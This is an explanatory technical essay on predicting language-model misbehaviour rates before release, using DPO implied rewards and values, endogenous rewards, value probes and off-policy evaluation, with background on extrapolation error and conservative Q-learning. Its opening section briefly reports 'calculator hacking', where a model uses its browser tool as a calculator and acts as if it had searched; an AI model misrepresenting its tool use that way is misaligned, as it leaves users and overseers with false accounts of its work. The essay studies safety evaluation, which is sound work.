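# Predicting how a language model will behave in deployment from value estimates learned offline from preference data

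## The prediction problem and the terms it needs

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training. The developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, records which one people prefer, and adjusts the model to give more responses like the preferred ones and fewer like the others. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places this stage after instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the model to answer a question, since a raw model tends to continue the text instead. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers often follows. Preference tuning mostly shapes style and tone, though developers have also used it from early on to make models less harmful.

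After preference tuning, the developer has the preference data, the tuned model and the *reference model*, which is the model as it was before tuning. The two models assign different probabilities to the same text, and anyone with access to both can use the difference to calculate a reward for each response and a value for each partial one. But before release, the developer wants to know how often the model will misbehave once people are using it. It is far from obvious that these rewards and values help predict that, or that another estimate from existing data would do better.

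The quantity to predict is a *deployment rate*, meaning how often a given misbehaviour occurs in real use. These rates can be very small. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. One kind was "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. This was the worst error of the 20, even though the method runs the new model itself on real conversations. Even at the higher rate, a random sample of 1,000 responses would have about a 70% chance of containing no cases.

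Outsiders can get hold of the same materials for some models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several open families, among them OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose makers have published the model both before and after preference tuning. The preference data can be public as well: *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses one set of 259,922 pairs from the OLMo team and another, UltraFeedback, of 61,135. There is a catch. In the OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families a further checkpoint follows the preference-tuned one, and that later checkpoint is the finished model. A comparison of the preference-tuned model with its reference leaves out whatever changed afterwards. (For the older Tülu 2 and Zephyr models the preference-tuned checkpoint is the last in the list, so the problem does not arise.)

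### From preferences to a tuned model

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers treat a language model as a policy in two ways. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as one action. Others treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and the prompt plus everything written so far as the situation. The whole-response version is simpler, but the token version suits questions about how a half-written response is likely to turn out.

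A *reward* is a number saying how good an action is. Preference data contain no such numbers. Each record holds a prompt, two or more responses and a note of which one won, and the judge is sometimes another language model standing in for a person. To get from choices to numbers, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

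P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Only the gap between the two rewards matters here, so adding ten to every reward changes none of the probabilities. With a gap of 0, each response is chosen half the time. The response with the higher reward is chosen 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. The formula also rules out circular preferences, where people prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁. Song and colleagues accept this restriction for the sake of the analysis.

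The classic recipe then has two steps. The developer first trains an *explicit reward model*, a separate scoring model, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Next the developer tunes the language model to earn high scores without straying far from where it started. Writing π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model, the goal is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

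The average is over prompts and π's responses to them. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over π's responses, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), and it is zero when the two models are identical. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

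This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible response, so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum for a real language model, because there are too many possible responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that the 2023 paper introduced, avoids computing it by training the language model directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model. The reward is then implicit in the model's probabilities. This *implied reward* is β times the log of the ratio between tuned and reference probability, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

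The formula describes the policy that maximises the objective exactly. Training approximates that policy, and how closely it does so is an empirical question.

### One prompt, three responses

To help distinguish the quantities, suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the model has only three possible responses. A is a helpful answer, B is a refusal, and C is a harmful recipe for making toxic gas. Let β be 1.

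| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Ideal tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful | 0.60 | 1 | 1.631 | 0.807 |
| B, refusal | 0.39 | 0 | 0.390 | 0.193 |
| C, harmful | 0.01 | −3 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

The products in the fourth column add up to Z = 2.021, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. Ideal tuning cuts the probability of the harmful response from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,000. If users sent this prompt 100,000 times, the reference model would give the harmful response about 1,000 times and the tuned model about 25 times.

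The ideal policy still refuses a fifth of the time, even though A is plainly better, because of the KL penalty. A policy that always gave A would get a reward of 1 and incur a KL penalty of 0.51, for a net of 0.49. This is worse than the unchanged reference model's net of 0.57. The ideal policy gets a reward of 0.81 and incurs a penalty of 0.10, for a net of 0.70.

An evaluator of a real model has much less information than this table provides. The true rewards are hidden, there are too many responses to list, and the tuned probabilities come from imperfect training.

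### Three numbers called "value"

In reinforcement learning, "value" has a settled meaning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the value V of a situation as the total reward to expect from there on if a given policy chooses the actions. The *Q-function* gives the value of taking a given action in a given situation and following the policy afterwards. V is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take.

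When a whole response counts as one action, the Q-values of A, B and C are their rewards, which are 1, 0 and −3. The value of the prompt is 0.57 under the reference model and 0.81 under the tuned one. The prompt and rewards are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the change in policy. A value always depends on both a policy and a reward, and people easily forget this when they talk about "the value" of a piece of text.

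Work on language models attaches the word, or something close to it, to three different quantities.

The **implied value** of a partial response is the expected future reward from that point, calculated from the tuned model's own probabilities. The reward here is whichever one would make this model the ideal policy. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed how to read a language model's raw outputs as a token-level Q-function. The implied value counts the KL penalty against the reward, so in the toy case it is 0.70 at the prompt, while the plain expected reward is 0.81. The paper also points out that some such reward exists for any language model, including a badly tuned one. The existence of an implied value is therefore no evidence that the reward behind it has much to do with safety.

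The **score of an explicit reward model** helps predict which of two finished responses the labellers would prefer, but it is a poor guide to unfinished ones. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained ordinary reward models of seven sizes and types and gave them only the first half of each response. They picked the eventual winner between 48% and 60% of the time, where guessing would get 50%, compared with between 84% and 94% on complete responses. Adding training terms that push each mid-response score towards the expected final score raised the best half-response figure to 88.9%. Despite the paper's title, an ordinary reward model therefore needs additional training to behave like a value function. The score's zero point is also set by convention, because preference pairs determine only the differences between scores, and developers often shift the scores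 so that they average zero.

The **safety value** is the probability that a response or conversation ends safely, given the text so far and the model that continues it. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define it by giving a finished response a reward of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so the expected reward is a probability. *ProbGuard* (2026) instead uses the probability of an unsafe ending. Estimating it involves letting the model finish the partial response many times, having a judge mark each completion safe or unsafe, and taking the average. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lets the judge give any score between 0 and 1. It also warns against applying the final verdict to every earlier stage of a response, because harmless openings such as "I" or "The" would then count as unsafe whenever something bad followed.

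The same opening text can have different safety values depending on which model writes the rest. Suppose that A and C both open with the word "Sure" and B does not. After "Sure", the safety value is 98.4% if the reference model continues and 99.97% if the tuned model does.

A safety value is the closest of the three to what a developer wants to know, and the toy case shows that the other two can be poor substitutes for it. A policy that gives A 95% of the time and C the other 5% has an expected reward of 0.80, almost the same as the ideal policy's 0.81, but it gives the harmful response 200 times as often.

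### Estimating from data already on file

*Offline learning* means learning from a fixed set of data, without trying anything out to collect more. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment. Nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals have records of what doctors did and how it turned out. The difficulty is that the new policy will choose different treatments from the doctors, and the records don't show what would have happened under those treatments. DPO is offline in this sense because it learns from pairs collected beforehand.

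*Off-policy evaluation* is the narrower task of using data from one policy to estimate how well another would do. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) apply it to language models. People have rated responses from an older model, but nobody has rated the responses a newer model has produced. The goal is to estimate the average rating people would give the newer model. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) pose the same problem for agents that browse websites or run code, where testing the new agent by running it costs money and may do irreversible damage.

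The textbook solution is to reweight the old data. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 responses from the reference model in the toy case, about 100 of them harmful. The tuned model gives the harmful response 0.025 times as often, so each of the 100 counts as 0.025 of a case. The evaluator gets the correct rate for the tuned model, about 2.5 harmful responses in 10,000, without running it.

This works because the old data contain every response the tuned model might give. *Coverage* is the degree to which that holds, measured by the ratio of a response's probability under the evaluated policy to its probability under the data source. In the toy case the largest ratio is 1.34, for response A, so coverage is excellent. If the tuned model could give a fourth response that the reference model never gave, the ratio would be infinite and no reweighting could help. Real responses are long, and the ratio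 for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A difference of 1% per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Xiang and colleagues cite this compounding as one reason the standard estimators become unreliable on language models.

A deployment rate depends on what users ask as well as on how the model answers, and users may later ask for things that don't appear in the data. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data and real use, in prompts or in responses.

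### Four views of what to do

Researchers hold four views that imply quite different ways to evaluate a *candidate model*, the model whose behaviour the evaluator wants to predict before release. An evaluator following *From r to Q* would read the value off the tuned model by comparing its probabilities with the reference model's token by token, and would look for places where the implied value drops. Offline reinforcement learning researchers have seen learned values go wrong outside the data, so they would check the data's coverage before trusting any such value. A third group, including Xiang and colleagues, would not use the implied reward for this purpose. They would choose the outcome that matters, have people label a sample for it, and estimate that outcome for the candidate model. Williams and colleagues would take real conversations from an earlier deployment, have the candidate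 model write the next response, and count how often it misbehaves.

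## The view that a tuned model already contains a value function

On this view, tuning a model with DPO also produces a reward model and a value function. To extract them, an evaluator needs only the tuned model, its reference model and some text to score. The algebra behind the claim is short and correct.

### How the normalising term cancels

The ideal tuned model multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by the sum Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

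r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implied reward, and nobody can compute the second. Rafailov and colleagues saw, in the paper that introduced DPO, that learning from preferences never requires it. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so subtracting one from the other removes it:

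r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

The probability that people prefer y₁ now depends only on probabilities that the two language models supply. DPO adjusts the tuned model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. If people chose y_w over y_l, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

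where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a reward gap into a probability. Each update pushes the winner's probability up relative to the loser's, and the updates are largest for pairs whose implied rewards are in the wrong order. The winner's own probability can still fall. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show a training run in which the implied rewards of winners and losers both decline while the gap between them grows.

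Rafailov and colleagues prove that for every reward function, there is another that has the log-ratio form and differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. In principle, then, a DPO-tuned model can represent any preferences that an explicit Bradley-Terry reward model can.

The question about household cleaners shows the result in numbers, again with β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Ideal tuned probability | Implied reward | True reward |
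|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful | 0.60 | 0.807 | 0.30 | 1 |
| B, refusal | 0.39 | 0.193 | −0.70 | 0 |
| C, harmful | 0.01 | 0.000246 | −3.70 | −3 |

Every implied reward is 0.70 below the true one, and 0.70 is log Z. The ranking is right, and so are the gaps: 1 between A and B, and 3 between B and C. An evaluator who knew only the two probability columns could recover everything about the rewards that preferences between these responses can reveal. (The missing 0.70 would be a different number for another prompt, which matters for any claim about absolute safety.)

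This works perfectly because the tuned model in the example is ideal. For real models, the closest check is an experiment in the DPO paper in which a small model, GPT-2-large, wrote movie reviews and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO earned more reward at any given KL divergence than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO had access to the true reward. DPO therefore came closer to the ideal trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but the experiment doesn't show how far from the ideal it remained.

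### From whole responses to single tokens

A value function also has to cover half-written responses. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat each token as an action a, chosen in a situation s that consists of the text so far. The next situation, s′, is that text with the new token added, so chance plays no part in this step. The process stops at an end-of-response token, after which there is no more reward.

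For a decision process like this with a KL penalty, reinforcement learning theory already supplies the ideal policy:

π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β], with V(s) = β log Σₐ exp[Q(s, a) / β]

A language model computes its probabilities in the same way. The network outputs a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. So the logits, scaled by β, can serve as Q-values. They are "soft" Q-values because V is a smoothed maximum over the possible next tokens.

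The next step is to find the reward that would make these Q-values correct. The Bellman equation, which links the value of one situation to the value of the next, is here

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(s′)

with V equal to zero once the response has ended. The logits supply Q and V, and the reference model supplies its own term, so the only unknown is r. Nothing in this calculation requires the model to be any good. That is why every language model is the ideal policy for some reward, although Rafailov and colleagues warn that the reward may not be well behaved. DPO's contribution is to pick a model whose reward fits the recorded preferences.

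Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, derive a similar one-to-one match between rewards and logits from little more than the chain rule of probability. Their version also shows why reading out a reward takes so little computation. Computing a reward from logits requires only the current step and the next, and all the steps can be done in parallel, whereas computing the right logits from a reward requires working backwards through every possible continuation. The match is exact for idealised models that can store any function. For models that only approximate the ideal, Blondel and colleagues prove bounds on the error.

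Combining the policy formula with the Bellman equation gives the result that matters most for an evaluator:

β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

A token's log-ratio is the reward for that token plus the change in value that it brings. Since people judge whole responses, it is natural to assume that all the reward comes at the end. Then r is zero for every earlier token, and when we add up the log-ratios, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains, at any point before the end, is

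sum of β log-ratios up to token t = V(after token t) − V(prompt)

So the running total shows how much the response's prospects have improved or worsened since the prompt.

Suppose again that A and C both open with "Sure". The reference model writes "Sure" 61% of the time and the tuned model 80.7%, so after that word the running total is 0.28 and the implied value has risen from 0.70 to 0.98. If a helpful answer follows, the total ends at 0.30. If the toxic gas recipe follows, it falls to −3.70, and the whole fall happens where the recipe departs from the helpful answer. This would be useful for safety if it worked on real models.

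Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that a version of the identity survives even if the tuned model is far from ideal. Take any two language models and define the reward of a complete response as β times its log-ratio. The running total after a partial response then equals

β log (average of exp(reward / β))

where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish. The proof takes one line: multiplying each completion's reference probability by its probability ratio gives its tuned probability, and the tuned probabilities of all completions add up to one.

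Yuan and colleagues call the implied value an exact expectation, which is not quite accurate. It is an exponential average that gives extra weight to good endings, so it always lies between the plain average and the value of the best possible ending. After "Sure", the plain average of the true rewards under the reference model is 0.93, the best ending is worth 1, and the implied value is 0.98. If C were worth −100 instead of −3, the plain average would fall to −0.66, but the implied value would still be 0.98. That is correct for an ideally tuned model, which would practically never go on to write C. But an evaluator who worries that the real model is less than ideal could not detect the danger of C from the implied value.

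### Do the values track anything?

The algebra guarantees that the numbers exist, but experiments are needed to show whether they correspond to anything people care about. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to tune Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. In their main example, the writer of the post has been offered an entry-level job at 38,000. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The implied reward per token was low at both errors and about the same as before on the other tokens. Feedback on whole summaries had taught the model something about which words were at fault, which is called *credit assignment*. The evidence is a handful of examples inspected by eye, and the researchers call for larger studies.

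The other experiment used *beam search*, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses and extends each one, instead of drawing one token at a time. According to the theory, searching for the most probable text under the tuned model is the same as searching for the text with the best reward and value. With five beams, the summaries' win rate against the summaries that people had preferred rose by 10–15%, on 256 posts with GPT-4 as the judge. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate dropped. The paper describes this as a sign of over-optimisation, where a search finds text that scores well without being good.

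Yuan and colleagues provide much stronger evidence, though in mathematics. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 problems with eight attempted solutions each, labeled only by whether the final answer was correct. They then used the log-ratios to score each step of new solutions, and from 4, 16 or 64 attempts chose the one whose lowest-scoring step scored highest. Averaged over three solution-writing models, the DPO version's choices were correct 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for single attempts. A rival scorer, whose step labels came from sampling many continuations, reached 47.8%. So the log-ratios carried information about unfinished work, which ordinary reward models mostly fail to capture without extra training.

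However, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities reached 45.8% without this training or a reference model, so more than half of the improvement over single attempts was available before Yuan and colleagues trained anything.

The other detail is a bigger problem for predicting behaviour. When Yuan and colleagues had the DPO-trained scorer solve problems itself, its accuracy was 25.8%, down from 45.2% before the training. The only version that got better at solving problems was the worst scorer. Learning useful values can evidently make a model behave worse. One response is to put the values in a separate model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Q-RM that trains such a model to output token-level Q-values from preference data. This may well produce better values, but it no longer relies on the tuned model already having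 them.

### A reward from next-token training alone

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and argue that preference tuning is unnecessary. They start from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from the behaviour of an expert who is presumably pursuing it. If the training text is the expert's behaviour, they prove, then the usual next-token training objective is equivalent to one form of inverse reinforcement learning, and the resulting logits are again soft Q-values. Solving the Bellman equation, this time with no reference model, gives what they call the *endogenous reward*:

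r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here α plays the role that β did earlier. When the reward is summed over a response, the values cancel as before, leaving α log π(y | x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The endogenous reward therefore ranks responses to a prompt by their probability under the model. For the reference model in the cleaners example, the log-probabilities are −0.51, −0.94 and −4.61. The order is right, but only because the harmful response was already rare.

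This view assumes that the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* states plainly. But text from the open web includes insults, scams and recipes for toxic gas, which are not optimal. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful output that fits its learned patterns. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the endogenous reward but calls this problem "mimetic bias", because the score measures statistical likelihood and a likely argument can still be wrong.

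The accompanying guarantee is also weak at realistic lengths. Li and colleagues prove that the preference probabilities predicted from the endogenous reward differ from the expert's by at most αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With α = 1 and a response of 500 tokens, an error of 0.004 on a single token raises the bound to 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

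On RM-Bench, a benchmark where a scorer has to pick the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best explicit reward model tested. On the safety pairs, the endogenous reward scored 91.2% and the same explicit model scored 95.7%. The endogenous reward scored 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. On the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

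A system prompt can also change the reward. The reward was higher for the preferred response in 76.9% of academic cases when the model was instructed to judge as an academic, and in 30.4% of the same cases when the instruction was suited to entertainment. Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to train that model further, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

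There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through preference tuning, so its RM-Bench score can't show what next-token training achieves by itself. The scores also differ from the quantity in the theorem because Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, as an appendix shows. In the mathematics training, each token counted for 5% less than the one before it, so the first 60 tokens carried about 95% of the total weight in responses of up to 1,024 tokens. It is hard to see how a proof about whole responses explains the success of a score that depends mostly on their openings.

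### Value-related neurons

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for value inside the network instead of calculating it from the output. It uses the soft Q-value equations only as motivation, and defines value as the probability that the model, continuing from a given point, will reach a correct answer. This is the safety value with "correct" in place of "safe", and unlike the implied value it requires labelled outcomes.

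Xu and colleagues use a *probe*, a small network that predicts something from another model's internal activations. During training, it learns to make each prediction match the one a token later, and the last prediction match the actual result. They then removed the probe's least important inputs. It did about as well with fewer than 1% of its inputs left, and they call these "value neurons".

The predictions are useful but modest. They are measured by AUC, the chance that a question the model will answer correctly gets a higher score than one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Before the model had written any tokens, the AUC averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, though choosing the best number of neurons in each case helped raise that figure. The length of the question alone gave 0.62. By the end of the response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

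To test whether these neurons affect performance, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, while zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. Recall of facts barely changed. The researchers call the result preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may include some with unusually large activations. Zeroing such neurons could impair a model's reasoning for reasons unrelated to value.

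Xu and colleagues trained another probe to predict how much each new paragraph would change the chance of a correct answer, and used it to choose among four candidates for every paragraph. Accuracy averaged 72.3% over three models. They also tried choosing by the log-ratio between the tuned model and its base model, which is the same kind of quantity as the implied reward. Accuracy was then 63.5%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random, and the log-ratio did not beat random choice on any of the three models.

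The most likely reason log-ratios helped Yuan and colleagues but not Xu and colleagues is that Yuan and colleagues trained a model specifically to be a scorer, whereas Xu and colleagues took the log-ratios of finished models as they were. An evaluator who receives a candidate model before release also has a finished model, so Xu and colleagues' negative result is the more relevant of the two. But three models and one benchmark can't settle the matter, and two of the three models were tuned with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

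### What an evaluator would gain

If the implied values were trustworthy, an evaluator could value a stored response by running it once through the tuned model and once through the reference model, then subtracting the log-probabilities. This would require no labeling and no new generations. By comparison, Yuan and colleagues calculate that valuing each step of a ten-step solution by sampling eight continuations takes 80 generations per problem. The running total of the log-probability differences also gives a value at every token, so an evaluator could search old conversations or incident records for the sentence where the value dropped.

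The evaluator would have to compare responses to the same prompt and ignore whether a score is above or below zero, because stored responses from the reference model will tend to have negative scores even if nothing is wrong with them. *From r to Q* shows that the implied reward, averaged over the reference model's own responses, is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the cleaners example it is −0.13.

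None of these researchers claims to predict safety in deployment. The DPO paper presents a training method and leaves open how well its policies generalise to new kinds of input. *From r to Q* claims to show early signs of credit assignment and to justify search. Yuan and colleagues claim that their method selects mathematical solutions better, and Li and colleagues claim that their reward can replace trained reward models. Xu and colleagues come closest to forecasting behaviour, since their probe predicts a model's success before it answers, but success here means a correct answer rather than a safe one.

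To use implied values for safety, an evaluator has to assume, among other things, that the reward behind people's choices drops when a response is unsafe and doesn't just track style or helpfulness. The 91.2% score on RM-Bench's safety pairs offers some indirect support, although it comes from the endogenous reward and from choosing between two finished responses.

The other assumption is that scores for stored text can be turned into a rate for text the model hasn't written yet. This is easy in the cleaners example because there is only one harmful response. Its implied reward of −3.70 means that tuning divided its probability by about 40, so dividing the reference model's rate by 40 gives the rate the evaluator wants. A real model could word the same recipe in millions of ways, and the score of a stored version describes only the change in that version's probability. Tuning could make every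 version on file 40 times rarer and leave the model just as likely as before to write a version that isn't on file.

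## The view from offline reinforcement learning that values fail outside the data

A learned value function assigns a number to any action, including actions absent from the data, with no indication of how many examples support that number. Researchers who train simulated robots from recorded data encountered this problem some years before DPO existed, and many of them regard it as the main obstacle in their field.

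### Extrapolation error

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) introduced the term *extrapolation error* for the error in a value estimate that arises when the evaluated policy reaches situations and chooses actions that are rare or missing in the data.

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" describes three causes of error in value estimates. The first is absent data. If the data contain no examples of an action in a given situation, the network has to generalize from similar examples, and its estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. The second is model bias, which arises when chance affects what happens after an action. If an action makes a robot fall one time in ten and the data contain three attempts, they will probably show no falls. The third is training mismatch. Training favors accuracy on actions that are common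 in the data, so estimates may be poor for actions that are rare there but that the evaluated policy takes often. Giving those actions more weight in training helps only if the data include some examples of them.

Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a standard algorithm called DDPG. A DDPG agent trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions that the first network rates highly. In each experiment one agent collected the data, and a second agent learned from those data without ever touching the simulator. The data came from three sources:

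- An agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, and the researchers kept everything it experienced. This was meant to give broad coverage.
- An agent trained for a million steps with less noise, while the second agent trained alongside it on the same records.
- A fully trained agent acted as an expert for a million steps.

The second agent did much worse than the data collector every time. This is most surprising in the side-by-side experiment, where both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The collector's value estimates stayed stable while the second agent's diverged. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this difference to the agents' different starting policies, which led them to different situations. The second agent also couldn't discover that it had overrated an action by trying it, as the collector could.

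Even with broad data, the learner's value estimates were highly unstable in the first experiment. Expert data may have been worse, since a record of flawless behaviour contains no information about what happens after a mistake. The learner soon began to choose actions that the expert never took, because it had overrated them, and its value estimates diverged rapidly.

### How choosing the maximum leads to overestimation

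Extrapolation error can make value estimates too high or too low, but it leads to overestimation when a policy selects the actions with the highest estimates. Q-learning selects the highest estimate at every training step. Levine and colleagues explain that its target for an action's value is the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value among the actions available next. Using one estimate as the training target for another is called *bootstrapping*.

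Suppose ten actions all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is too high by about 1.54 on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error. This average overestimate rises to about 2.5 with 100 actions and about 4.4 with 100,000, which is roughly the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

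Bootstrapping then passes the error backward, because the inflated estimate becomes part of the target for the previous step, where taking another maximum adds more error. If every step has ten actions with new errors of this kind, the estimate at the start of a ten-step task is too high by about 15.4, even though every action's true value is zero.

Actions with little data make this worse. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses a one-step problem in which the error in each action's estimated value has a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of tries. Suppose that nine actions have 100 tries each, a tenth has one try, and all ten are equally good. The tenth will have the highest estimate about 44% of the time, and when it does, that estimate will be too high by about 0.9 on average. A policy that picks the action with the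 highest estimate therefore tends to favour actions with little data.

Neural networks add a feedback loop, which Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*. A network gives similar values to similar inputs. If it overrates an unseen action, the training targets for nearby actions rise, which can push the unseen action's value higher still. The estimates can grow without limit. An agent that can act in the world eventually tries the action and corrects the estimate, but an offline learner can't try it.

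### Staying near the data or assuming the worst

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to keep the policy close to the data. Their method, BCQ, trains a generative model to propose actions like the recorded ones, adjusts the proposals slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It matched or beat the data collector in all three experiments, and its value estimates stayed stable. It also clearly beat an expert that was made to act at random 30% of the time. But BCQ makes the values reliable by changing the policy, and an evaluator has to assess the candidate model as it is.

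Gulcehre and colleagues instead train without taking a maximum over actions. They estimate the value of the policy that collected the data and look for better actions only once, at deployment. This reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude. That one search can still pick an overrated action, so they also train the network to rank recorded actions from successful episodes above the alternatives.

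*Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the policy free and lowers the values. It adds a term to the training loss that pushes down the values of actions the policy favours and pushes up the values of actions in the data. For a one-step problem with plenty of data, the result is

estimated Q(a) = r(a) − α · [π(a) / π_data(a) − 1]

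Here π is the evaluated policy, π_data is the policy that collected the data, and α sets the degree of caution. If π takes an action twice as often as π_data does, the action's estimated value is reduced by α. Averaged over π's actions, the estimate never exceeds the true value.

Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with the values the policies actually achieved, using three sets of Hopper recordings. The table gives the predicted value minus the achieved value. Two columns show a common safeguard, training several networks and taking the lowest estimate. The BEAR method keeps the policy near the data.

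| Recordings | Conservative Q-learning | Lower of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

Only conservative Q-learning's estimates stayed below the true values on all three. The lowest estimate from 20 networks was still thousands too high, presumably because networks trained on the same data can be wrong in the same direction.

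This caution lowers the estimate more as the policy moves further from the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the average shortfall is the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, multiplied here by α. In the household cleaners example, with the reference model as the data source and α = 1, the ideal tuned model has a true expected reward of 0.81 and a conservative estimate of 0.63. A policy that gave the helpful answer 95% of the time, refused the other 5% and never gave the harmful recipe would have a true expected reward of 0.95. This policy is better and safer, but its conservative estimate would be only 0.44 because it differs more from the reference model.

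Kumar and colleagues prove the guarantee for values stored in a table, for linear functions and for some neural networks, but not for deep networks in general. It also requires the constant α to be large enough to outweigh the sampling error, and the derivation assumes that every action has some probability in the recorded data, which excludes actions with no data.

Jin and colleagues give the most general argument for pessimism. They subtract from each estimate a margin that is, with high probability, at least as large as its error. A policy that maximises the reduced estimates falls short of the best possible policy by at most twice the total margin along the best policy's path. The theorem doesn't require the data to cover everything, because large margins keep the policy away from bad actions with little data. They also prove that for one family of problems no method can do much better.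 In practice, it is hard to find a valid margin for a large neural network, because the margin has to be widest where there are no data to calibrate it.

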